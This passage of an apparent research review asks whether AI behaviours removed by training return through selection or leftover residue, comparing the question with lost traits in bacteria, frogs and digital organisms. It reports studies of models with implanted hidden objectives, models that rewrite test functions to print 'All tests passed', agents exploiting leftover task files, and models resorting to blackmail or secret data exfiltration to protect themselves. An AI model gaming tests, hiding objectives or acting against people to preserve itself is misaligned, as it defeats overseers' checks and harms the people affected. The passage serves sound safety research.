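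SFT on correct answers brought the small models' exploit rates down to between 26% and 34%. Clean models that never had the implant scored 33% to 44% before ordinary training on correct answers and 28% to 30% after it. The report concludes that SFT erased the hidden objective rather than merely suppressing it, which goes further than the evidence. A model can behave at the baseline rate and still have a trace of the objective in its weights, as the experiments on unlearned facts repeatedly showed for facts. The baseline is also uncertain, because elsewhere the same report gives rates of 13% to 25% for untouched small models. Compared with those figures, the implanted models would still be following cues more after SFT than they did originally.

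Further training on correct answers didn't revive the behaviour. The average exploit rate fell from 47.3% to 32.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cleanup, and from 88.7% to 36.1% in models that the original cleanup had left almost unchanged. However, further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, raised the average rate slightly, from 47.3% to 51.5%.

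The largest return was on GPT-OSS-20B. A DPO cleanup had reduced its use of metadata tags from 99.0% to 31.0%, and a further round of DPO raised it to 90.5%. The model had followed such tags 88.5% of the time before the implant, which added only about ten percentage points. Nearly all of the return was therefore to its original behaviour, though it could easily be mistaken for the revival of an implanted objective. The researchers would need to give the untouched model the same training and see whether its rate stayed near 88.5% to find out whether the second round of DPO favoured the tags.

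In He and colleagues' study, the base GPT-OSS-20B followed hints only 26.1% of the time, although two of the four kinds of hint were also grading code and metadata. The two studies' questions, cues and scoring must differ too much for their percentages to be compared, so some of the disagreement between them probably comes from differences in measurement.

Further supervised training also had opposite effects in the two studies, raising hint-following in He and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B and lowering it in the unfinished report. This may be because the models started from different points. He and colleagues' removals had pushed the rate far below that of the base model, leaving plenty of room for a rise, while many models in the unfinished report were still well above the clean baseline. The training data may also have mattered. He and colleagues used long solutions in mathematics and programming,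 whereas the unfinished report used multiple-choice questions much like those in its test, and training a model to answer such questions correctly is close to a second round of cleanup.

The unfinished report recommends SFT as the only reliable way to remove a hidden objective and finds reinforcement learning erratic, but He and colleagues get their best results from a form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use on an organism that cheats every time than on one that cheats 70% of the time, for a reason that also matters when a trait fails to return.

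### When every sampled answer earns the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every answer in a group scores the same. If the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards in a group as

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

where p is the probability of a good answer and g is the number of answers in the group. With groups of eight and p = 0.02, the expected variance is about 0.017. The average is small because most groups have no variance at all: the chance that all eight answers are bad is 0.98⁸, or 85%. If p is exactly zero, no group ever contains a contrast, and the run can continue indefinitely without the reward changing the model.

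In every failed reinforcement learning run logged in the unfinished report, all the sampled answers followed the cue and every advantage was zero. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable answers more likely, didn't help Qwen3-4B. Even at a temperature of 2, none of the 30 groups of eight answers included an honest one. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO reduced the use of grading code from 100% to 17.8% with one random seed and 23.0% with another, but left it at 100% with a third. The reward penalised cheating equally in all three runs, but someone who saw only the third might have concluded that the objective didn't penalise cheating, or even rewarded it.

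Selection for a removed trait can be hard to detect when the trait is rare. Suppose that removal leaves the trait in one answer in a thousand, and that answers with the trait receive higher rewards. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, 99.2% of groups would contain no example of the trait, so its rate could stay flat for a long time. A flat rate is evidence against selection only if the trait appeared in the samples often enough for training to reward it.

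*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a standard run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight responses, 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had identical rewards within the group. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. In those steps, the only training signal is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may still have the removed trait.

He et al. attribute GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B, where the exploit rate was 71.9% before training and 74.8% after it, to a lack of contrast among the sampled answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%, and a run with no learning signal would have left the model unchanged. But a short round of SFT before GRPO brought the exploit rate down to 1.3%, presumably because the samples then included some honest answers. PEARL reached 1.6% without that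 SFT round. It had the model continue from many different cut-off answers, and from some of them the model could produce both good and bad continuations in the same group.

### How the method of further training affects wash-out

An implanted behaviour can also fade under unrelated training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) call this wash-out in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Their main experiments studied a desirable implanted behaviour. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers that express a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to act against people to protect itself. De la Fuente and Conmy measured this with invented scenarios in which a model can let someone die or secretly copy data out of a company's systems. The average rate of such misbehaviour was between 40% and 46% for the base model and about 10% for the fine-tuned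 one.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model on generic instructions with answers written by Qwen3-32B, the base model. Misbehaviour rose again, and at the worst point the model had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model. Fine-tuning had thus removed a trait that unrelated training brought back. Nobody had implanted this trait, so the case is closer to what developers face than an artificial cheating habit is. The result also fits well with a drift towards the base model, as expected given that the base model wrote the answers. Subliminal transfer through those answers may also have played a part.

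A second version of the model was trained on documents about the philosophy before fine-tuning, and it lost only 39% of its improvement under the same training. In a separate comparison, the order of the data mattered even more. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed generic answers into the philosophy training from the start, the rate of misbehaviour was 4%. In an older run that added generic answers only after the philosophy training, the rate was 41%, about the same as the base model's. Scores on hard science questions were similar in both cases, at 69% and 71%. So a model can apparently fit the generic answers and still behave well, and the return of misbehaviour in the older run doesn't show that fitting those answers required it.

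Wash-out also depended on which weights the later training changed. Many fine-tuning experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. De la Fuente and Conmy started from one model with the implanted behaviour and continued its training in three ways:

- They kept training the adapter that held the behaviour.
- They merged that adapter into the main weights and trained a new one.
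- They trained all the weights.

The behaviour faded most when training continued on the same adapter, plausibly because that adapter contained everything the implant had changed, so even small updates affected the relevant weights. The comparison used low learning rates, and most of the curves come from a single seed, so the order of the methods could change under other conditions. But the data and the loss were the same in each case, so a difference in how quickly a behaviour fades or returns may reflect the choice of training method, which researchers often make to save memory.

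Whether training updates all the weights or only an adapter can also affect removal. He and colleagues implanted two faults in a model, hint-following and writing insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, then trained only against hint-following. GRPO on all the weights also reduced insecure code from 100% to 41.5%, close to the base model's 45.5%, but GRPO on an adapter left it at 89.5%. SFT on all the weights left it at 86.0%, even though it cut hint-following to 0.8%. An adapter may thus confine a removal to the examples used in training, and leave more behind for later training to revive.

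The scenario tests also need care. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one model they had used as a grader reported about twice as many deaths as it should have, and the size of the error varied between the models it graded. In another case, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both in the same session. Someone comparing a model before and after further training could mistake an 8-point difference like this for the return of the removed behaviour.

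### A realignment that depended on answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how readily a model moves back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then the risky advice again. The risky advice made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, as insecure code had done with GPT-OSS-20B. As few as 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove this misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

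The trait stayed away even when the model was trained again on the data that had taught it, but this may not mean the removal was durable. Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, the near-instant realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

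These experiments don't establish how the longer answers protected the model. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, and they may also have taught a style that the short risky answers could not easily displace. Either way, the fact that the misalignment did not return in the first experiment is weak evidence about how safe and risky advice compete. The safe answers that He and colleagues used against broad misalignment averaged about 300 words, so it would be sensible to check whether those removals also last when the safe answers are the same length as the answers in the later training.

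## Reinforcement learning runs in which a behaviour fades and returns

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately removed a trait and then trained the model again. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang describe a behaviour that faded and returned within a single reinforcement learning run with a fixed reward function. They also varied how much the model could gain by behaving differently, and recorded how this affected when the behaviour returned.

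### Test rewriting that fades and comes back

Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They used GRPO, with 16 problems per step and 16 answers to each. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests with one of their own. Nobody prompted them to do this, but a replacement that always reported success would earn the full 3.5 points.

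From the first step, a large share of the answers contained a rewritten test function. Most of these rewrites failed because they included real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. At step 5, for instance, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are one edit apart, and a check that wrongly required "no" for "abc" and "abdc". The answer earned 0.5 points. From about step 10, the models moved away from rewriting and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting, but their test functions now only printed a message such as "All tests passed". These rewrites worked, and they dominated the rest of the 200-step run. The pattern was the same with five random seeds for each model.

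The payoff advantage of rewriting seems to have changed sign during the run. Suppose that every answer compiles, that a share q of the honest answers are correct and that a share h of the rewrites succeed. Honest answers then earn 0.5 + 3q on average and rewrites earn 0.5 + 3h, so

D = 3(h − q)

At first h was close to zero, and a model that solved even a few problems did better without rewriting. Functions that only print a message always succeed, so as they spread, h rose towards 1 and D became positive.

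The behaviour that came back therefore differed somewhat from the one that had faded. Whether the trait faded and returned depends on how it is defined, because the models replaced the test function both early and late in training but may hardly have been cheating at the start. Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but programmers often add checks to their own code for honest reasons, and the early rewrites may have come from the same habit. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems honestly gave the models a better idea of what a passing answer looks like, which made the later rewrites more effective. A simpler explanation is that a few empty test functions turned up by chance and earned full marks when hardly anything else did.

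Another of their runs works as a control, although they included it as a baseline for coding ability. They trained the same two models on the same problems without access to the test function, so rewriting it brought no reward. When they tested these models with access, the rate of rewriting was 2.5% for Phi-4-mini and 1.9% for Llama, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% for the models trained with access. For each model, both runs started with the same tendency to rewrite, so that tendency can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the reward drove the second rise. The evidence would be stronger if the control had started at step 25 of the main run, after the retreat, because the two runs would then have shared the same training up to the return.

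### Making honest reward scarcer

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to rewriting because honest solving earned so little reward. They tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to rewriting, but Llama, which still solved fewer of them, did.

The easier problems reduced how far a successful rewrite stood out from the other answers. They didn't make honesty score higher than a successful rewrite, since a correct solution also gets 3.5 points and honest answers sometimes fail. In a group of 16 with one successful rewrite, one correct solution and 14 failures, GRPO gives the rewrite an advantage of 2.65. With one rewrite, 12 correct solutions and three failures, its advantage is only 0.48, and the correct solutions get the same. Honest solving starts with a much larger share of the second group and each correct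 solution is reinforced as strongly as the rewrite, so honest solving can easily take over before rewriting becomes common. Rewriting is therefore a favoured trait here rather than a required one, since Phi-4-mini reached a high score without it when the problems were easy enough.

Easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways too, such as program length, so Wu and Tang also ran a more precise test. They let at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct answers contribute to each update, out of 256 answers per step. The lower the limit, the shorter the honest phase and the sooner both models returned to rewriting.

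The return came sooner as the limit fell, which is much stronger evidence of selection than the return alone. Every run began from the same weights, so residue and familiarity from pre-training were the same under every limit, and neither explains this trend. Selection would produce it, because a lower limit weakens the reinforcement of rewriting's main competitor. If the limit had no effect, the five return times would fall into exactly this order by chance only once in 120 times, and Wu and Tang saw the trend in both models.

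However, the limit applied at every step, not just after rewriting had declined. With fewer correct answers counted, early training may also have reduced rewriting less, leaving it at a higher level when it began to rise. An earlier return could therefore reflect a smaller decline as well as a better reward for rewriting. Imposing the limit only from step 25, on copies of one partly trained model, would have separated these two explanations.

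Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide some independent support for the idea that scarce honest reward matters. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems with two small Qwen3 models, most of them with a similar loophole in the tests. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheat. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues think this may be because it grouped the hard problems late in training, when correct answers were rare and competed only weakly with cheating, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

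In their runs, a model that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one that rarely cheated, so the starting level alone does not reliably predict a return. In the replicator model, this can happen only if the payoff advantage differs between the two. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make the onset earlier, presumably because a rare cheat was then more likely to appear and be rewarded.

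Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset. It tracks the probability of correct, cheating and other answers for each problem, and learns from past runs how rewarding an answer to one problem changes the answers to the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%. The timing of the takeover therefore seems to follow regular patterns of reinforcement. But cheating earned full reward in all of these runs, so they can't show what would have happened without that reward.

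Wu and Tang's models were also unusual in writing their own test functions from the first step. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes what can happen without such a start, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole. When the researchers filtered the fine-tuning data so that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not pick up a tendency to cheat, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the score for genuine solutions reached about 0.78. A rewarded loophole is therefore not enough if the model hardly ever tries it. The frequent rewriting at the start of Wu and Tang's runs may have been necessary for the later takeover, even though the reward was responsible for the growth.

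A habit of cheating on automatic checks is unlikely to be left over from the models' earlier reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 because developers had not yet made reinforcement learning with such checks a standard part of training.

### Lowering the reward and blocking the behaviour

Wu and Tang also compared several ways of limiting rewriting, most of which rely on a measurement of the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut and the other does not. In one pair, a company counts closed support tickets, and the speaker either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference in internal activity between the two sentences in a pair gives a "shortcut direction". An answer's shortcut score is high if the activity behind it points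 strongly in that direction. A randomly chosen rewrite scored higher than a randomly chosen other answer 97% of the time.

Generation-time suppression removes the shortcut direction from the model's activity while it writes its training answers, but leaves the reward unchanged. Wu and Tang's own method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of answers whose shortcut score is above the group average. One version subtracts a penalty, and the other multiplies the reward by a factor. For comparison, they also penalised answers that another language model judged to be exploiting the tests. The table shows how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they had access, and what share of test problems they solved without it:

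| Method | Phi-4-mini: rewrites | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: rewrites | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

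Wu and Tang conclude that acting on the training signal works better than acting on generation, because training can still change the model's weights to get around a direction that is blocked during generation. That is plausible, and we would expect it if the objective selects for the behaviour, since rewriting still earned full reward. But the subtracted penalty also acts on the training signal, and it did only slightly better than generation-time suppression.

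The size of the penalty may matter more. Without a penalty, a successful rewrite whose shortcut score is one standard deviation above its group's average earns 3.5 points. The subtracted penalty reduces this to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 points for an honest program that compiles but fails. The multiplied penalty reduces it to about −1.6. When Wu and Tang halved the multiplied penalty's strength, the same rewrite would still have earned about 0.9 points, and Phi-4-mini's rewriting rate was 84.0%. So rewriting remained the majority behaviour under the subtracted and halved penalties, which left it worth more than an honest failure, and became a minority behaviour under the full multiplied penalty.

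The multiplied penalty similarly cut rewriting in two larger Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning, from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other. None of these experiments continued training without the penalty. If the payoff explanation is right, rewriting would probably rise again once rewrites earned 3.5 points, especially if it started at 15% or more.

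### Learned conduct under a reward for the task alone

The opposite approach is to teach good conduct first and then change the reward so that only the task counts. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, did this with very small neural networks that have two hidden layers of 32 units and process no language. Each network chose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct in 144 situations. Its two inputs were numbers representing what was at stake in the task and in the rule. In 60 of the situations, the first environment, which stands for human judgement, never rewarded the task, and choosing the task in these situations counts as a violation. A real-world example might be an assistant handling a document that it should never share.

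The networks first met each situation about 139 times in the human environment. They then met each one about 21 times in a sandbox that always rewarded the task. Brennan and colleagues varied two features of the training. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others used REINFORCE to increase the reward of their own actions. Some trained only on the newest observation. Others used full replay, drawing their training examples at random from everything they had met so far. The table gives the average probability of a violation:

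| Training | Before the sandbox | After the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, no replay | below 0.7% | at least 99.9% |
| Prediction, full replay | below 0.1% | 12.3% |
| REINFORCE, no replay | about 0% | 100% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |

Without replay, good conduct collapsed almost immediately. The prediction networks reached 99.9% after 3.5 encounters with each situation, and passed 99% within five encounters at every learning rate Brennan and colleagues tried.

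Replay is a form of memory, as they describe it, but it also changes the objective. At the end of the sandbox phase, a network with full replay was still training mostly on cases from the human environment. For a situation in which humans never reward the task, its records contained about 139 cases that rewarded conduct and 21 that rewarded the task. The task was the rewarded action in 13% of these cases, and the prediction network violated the rule 12% of the time. The REINFORCE network favours whichever action earns more on average, which was still conduct. It would presumably switch to the task once the sandbox cases outnumbered the human ones, after roughly 139 encounters, but the experiment stopped at 21. Its near-zero violation rate is therefore weak evidence that replay would protect good conduct indefinitely.

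The number of encounters before the switch is easy to calculate for a learner that simply counts. Brennan and colleagues' counting learner begins as if it had seen each action rewarded once. After n_H encounters that reward conduct and n that reward the task, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

This reaches one half when n equals n_H, so undoing ten times as much good experience takes ten times as much bad experience. Occasional violations begin much earlier. If an evaluator checks one decision per encounter, the median time to the first violation is close to √(2 n_H ln 2) when n_H is large. With 1,000 good encounters, violations become the majority after 1,000 encounters in the sandbox, but the evaluator will more likely than not have seen one after 37. Checking many copies of the learner at once would reveal a violation sooner.

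The prediction network with full replay behaved much like the counting learner. When Brennan and colleagues gave it about 14, 139 or 1,389 good encounters per situation, violations reached one half after 15, 129 and 1,197 encounters in the sandbox, respectively. Without replay, they reached one half after a single encounter in all three cases. The sandbox was the same for every network, so the speed of the return depended almost entirely on how much past data remained in training.

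Brennan and colleagues also ran the two environments in reverse order, with about 14 sandbox encounters per situation before the human environment. Without replay, the prediction network's violations fell below 10% within about 30 training rounds, which is less than one encounter per situation. With full replay, the network still violated the rule about 10% of the time after 139 good encounters per situation, because it was still training on old sandbox cases. Replay preserves whichever behaviour the network learned first, good or bad. A developer who saw the remaining violations might wrongly conclude that the human environment rewarded them.

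Brennan and colleagues chose in advance what the sandbox would reward, so these returns are a known case of selection rather than a discovery about the objective. They are useful for seeing how much the speed varies. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model, and they stress that their results from small networks don't establish that deployed models work the same way.

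### Reasoning that outlasts its use

A behaviour can persist without a payoff advantage for reasons other than old training examples. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that by the end of training much of this text no longer helps the model and is left over from earlier in training, like a vestigial organ.

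The argument uses a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, the model gets some decisions right by luck. Reinforcement learning then makes the entire response more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the decision. Later, the model learns to apply the rule directly as it gives its decision. From then on the reasoning neither raises nor lowers the reward, so nothing in the reward pushes the model to drop it.

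To test this, Andy Arditi, a researcher who had worked on the loan model, made the trained model give its decision immediately. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases. Without reasoning, it did so in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions and in 81.3% under instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. The post concludes that the model can usually follow the rule without its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

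That may be a little generous, because if guessing would give 50%, the model kept only about half of its advantage over guessing under the original instructions and 63% under the modified ones. The improvement from changing the instructions shows that format matters, but not that it explains the whole drop. Some of the reasoning could still be useful, so the result is better evidence that part of it has become unnecessary than that all of it has.

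Other results on the loan model support the claim that reasoning about an attribute is a correlated trait, one that rises when it accompanies reward. Arditi and colleagues tried hidden rules based on different attributes of the applicant, such as income or gender. After training, the model tended to mention an attribute more often if using it in the reasoning had been correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had been correlated with wrong ones. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income. A model that considers income will usually conclude that these applicants should be rejected, which is wrong under the rule, so training favours reasoning that ignores income or plays it down.

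A commenter on the post objects that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on familiar inputs. The author agrees that a length penalty would probably remove it, but worries that it would also encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The objection limits the argument to training without a length penalty. Such a penalty makes useless reasoning reduce the reward, which it otherwise barely affects. Since a trait that doesn't affect the reward can simply persist, its survival through long training is no evidence that the objective selects for it.

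For the same reason, reasoning of this kind shouldn't return if somebody removes it and resumes training on the outcome alone. If it did, that would suggest it still helped, or that something else was restoring it, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model that still reasons at length. Arditi's test blocked the reasoning only while the model was answering, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning would return under further training.

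### Developers' own records

AI companies sometimes describe behaviours that persisted or spread despite their efforts to stop them. Because these behaviours arose in full-scale training without anyone implanting them, the accounts can show that a problem occurs outside small experiments. They are much weaker evidence of its cause, because companies usually change many things between one model and the next and rarely train a second model that differs only in the suspected cause. Companies also choose which cases to publish.

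OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward meant for good answers accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

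This is good evidence that the reward selected for the metaphors in the Nerdy personality. The remaining third of the mentions came from modes that the faulty reward was not meant to shape, and The Decoder attributes their spread to a feedback loop in training. In those modes, the habit looks more like a correlated trait or a copied one. OpenAI turned off the personality in March and removed the faulty reward, yet early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, also showed a tendency to mention goblins. The habit may have persisted after the reward was removed, but the new model may instead have done much of its training before the fix, or learned from text that older models had written. The order of events can't distinguish these possibilities, but testing a copy of GPT-5.5 trained without the faulty reward or any of the older models' answers could.

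Anthropic has asked a similar question about one of its own models: whether a behaviour was selected by training or left over from before it. In tests that put an AI system in charge of a simulated task, some models resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts to protect their goals, a problem known as agentic misalignment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether later training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or whether it came from the pre-trained model and later training had failed to discourage it enough. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat, which would have given the model little practice with such tasks.

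Anthropic has since reduced the misbehaviour in held-out tests by training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, examples of good answers to difficult questions and a wider range of environments. This doesn't show whether the original cause was a faulty reward or an inherited tendency, because the added training could have counteracted either. Measuring the misbehaviour at several points in the original training would give better evidence. If the pre-trained model already showed it and reinforcement learning never increased it, an inherited tendency would be much more likely. A rise during reinforcement learning would point towards a faulty reward.

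A developer can also remove a behaviour from a model and leave the reward for it in place. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes cheating on tasks in which an AI agent fixes bugs in existing software. Files left over from setting up the task sometimes revealed the solution. The developers wrote training examples to discourage such behaviour and cleaned up the environments. They then had another AI agent search the environments for ways to cheat. It found many that they had not seen during training and had missed in the clean-up. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat in any environment.

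If cheating had returned before that search, the remaining loopholes would have been enough to explain it, because they would have rewarded cheating even in a model with no trace of the old habit. The return would not have shown that the corrective examples had only suppressed cheating. The search makes loopholes a less likely explanation for any later return, although a model that is better at finding them than the search agent may still discover one.

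## Lost traits that return in evolution and animal learning

Biologists and psychologists routinely use controls that AI companies can rarely afford. Biologists can grow many populations of bacteria from a single colony, and psychologists can put matched groups of rats through slightly different training. They have also studied the return of lost traits for much longer than machine-learning researchers have, and some of their experiments separate selection from residue quite well.

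### Dollo's law and the decay of unused genes

In the 1890s, the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that evolution doesn't reverse itself. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (2025) gives a modern version of his law, in which a lost structure can't reappear because mutations build up in the genes needed to form it. While an animal uses an organ, selection removes mutations that damage those genes. Once the organ is gone, the genes can decay unless they have another function. Dollo's law is therefore mainly a claim about residue, and it implies that the residue eventually decays too far for even strong selection to rebuild the old structure.

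The review also mentions reported exceptions, including lost structures that researchers brought back with genetic engineering or drugs. If a drug makes a lost structure reappear in a single animal, selection can't explain its return, so the means of building the structure must have survived.

Exceptions in nature are harder to establish because nobody observed the loss. *Re-evolution of lost mandibular teeth in frogs* uses a dated family tree of 170 amphibian species to argue that one genus, *Gastrotheca*, regained teeth in its lower jaw after more than 200 million years. The paper calls the case incontrovertible but notes that other researchers have questioned similar claims as artefacts of method. Most frogs have kept teeth in the upper jaw, so the genes for making teeth have probably stayed in use. If so, the frogs are an exception to Dollo's law that lost structures do not return, but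 they are consistent with the argument that unused genes decay.

### A flagellum rebuilt with a nitrogen regulator

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* swims with a flagellum, a rotating filament. A protein called FleQ switches on the genes that build it. In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system* (2015), Taylor, Mulley and colleagues deleted the gene for FleQ in a strain that also couldn't slide across surfaces. They placed these immotile bacteria on soft agar, where they soon used up the nearby food and had to move or starve. Within 96 hours, slow-spreading mutants appeared, followed by fast-spreading ones with flagella.

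Two mutations account for the return. Normally, when nitrogen is scarce, a sensor called NtrB activates a regulator called NtrC, which switches on genes for taking up nitrogen. NtrC is distantly related to FleQ and shares about 30% of its amino acids. The first mutation changed one amino acid in NtrB, probably causing it to activate NtrC all the time. The surplus of active NtrC then switched on flagellum genes as well. The second mutation changed one amino acid in the part of NtrC that binds to DNA, which shifted its activity away from nitrogen uptake and towards the flagellum.

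Gene activity rose in the same two steps. The gene for flagellin, the protein that forms the filament, was 128 times less active in the immotile strain than in normal bacteria. It was 1.7 times less active than normal after the first mutation, and 3.6 times more active than normal after the second.

Taylor and colleagues found much the same order of mutations in other populations and in a second strain. Of the nine slow-spreading lineages they list, six had a mutation in the gene for NtrB, and the other three had mutations in related genes that should also raise the level of active NtrC. All 16 of their fast-spreading descendants had a mutation in the gene for NtrC.

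Random mutation alone could hardly have produced this result. Mutants resistant to an antibiotic arose in the immotile strain at a frequency of about 2.5 in 100 million, so a particular mutation normally stays very rare unless it helps cells multiply. However, movement may not have been the only advantage, because both kinds of mutant also grew faster than their immotile ancestor in shaken nutrient broth, where swimming presumably brings little benefit. If they also grew faster on the agar, the flagellum could have been partly a correlated trait. Keeping the immotile strain in shaken broth for several days and counting the NtrB mutants would show how much of their success was unrelated to movement.

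Residue of the old trait was just as important. In a commentary on the experiment, *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (2015), Taylor and colleagues point out that the deletion left the cell with a fully functional set of flagellum genes, so the bacteria only needed another way to switch them on. If the deletion had removed those genes too, two small mutations couldn't have rebuilt a flagellum, however strongly selection favored one.

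The trait that returned also wasn't quite the original. The new regulator is probably always active, so the cells can no longer adjust their flagella or nitrogen uptake to the surroundings, and they grow poorly when ammonium is their only nitrogen source. This poor growth affects how soon swimming returns. Altamirano, in a thesis at the University of Reading, found that it returned after an average of 2.9 days on glutamine or glutamate but 5.5 days on ammonium. The bacteria had lost the same gene in each case, so a slower return needn't mean that the removal was more thorough or that movement was less useful.

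Later experiments tested whether the return depended on NtrC. According to *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, bacteria without the gene for NtrC can still regain swimming through mutations in another sensor-and-regulator pair. Blocking the nitrogen route therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait is gone for good. FleQ and NtrC belong to a family of 22 related regulators, so there are other candidates for restoring swimming.

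So many populations took the same route partly because the same mutation kept occurring, and not just because selection favoured it over the alternatives. *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* traces the repeatability to a spot in the DNA that mutates unusually often. Silent changes, which alter the DNA but not the protein it codes for, can create or destroy this hotspot.

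### Digital organisms that lost a complex function

Yedid (2007), in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, could trace every ancestor of an organism that regained a lost trait, because the organisms were short computer programs. They live in Avida, a software environment where they copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources that they obtain by performing logic operations. The hardest of the nine operations is EQU, which compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they match.

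Yedid let 100 populations evolve for 100,000 updates. An update is the time in which each program executes 30 instructions on average. Yedid then cut the supply of resources to a hundredth of its previous level for 5,000 updates. The scarcity favoured simple programs that copied themselves quickly, and most populations lost the ability to perform EQU. Yedid then restored the supply and let the populations evolve for another 100,000 updates.

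Of the 78 populations that had evolved EQU and lost it, 52 (67%) regained it. Only 3 of the 13 populations that had never had EQU (23%) gained it in the same period. Yedid concludes that the return of EQU depended on its earlier evolution. That may be right, but those 13 populations are a poor control for never having evolved EQU, because they had already failed to evolve it for 100,000 updates and whatever prevented them could still have been present.

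In the first half of the experiment, 87 of the 100 populations evolved EQU from the original ancestor in 100,000 updates. By that baseline, populations that had lost EQU were less likely to evolve it than populations starting from the ancestor. Scarcity had also removed many of the simpler operations, and Yedid cites earlier Avida experiments in which EQU didn't evolve unless simpler operations were also rewarded.

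The family trees show that in most populations EQU evolved a second time, in different programs. In 31 of the 52 populations, it returned in a lineage that had never performed it, and in about 20 of these the original EQU performers had left no descendants by the end of the scarcity. Data on whole populations would show only that EQU disappeared and came back.

To test whether the old lineages could still evolve EQU, Yedid took the most common survivor of those lineages from each population that still had one and started 20 new populations from it. EQU returned in 444 of the 640 new populations (69%) whose source population had regained it in the main experiment, and in 180 of the 260 (69%) whose source population had not. The populations that failed to regain EQU in the main experiment had therefore probably been unlucky, or other programs had crowded out the promising ones.

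Residue of the old trait sped up its return. Yedid also started new populations from ancestors of programs that had regained EQU. EQU returned in 83% of the populations whose ancestor's lineage had once performed it and in 65% of the others. The difference in success wasn't statistically significant across Yedid's categories, but the lineages with a history of EQU regained it significantly sooner.

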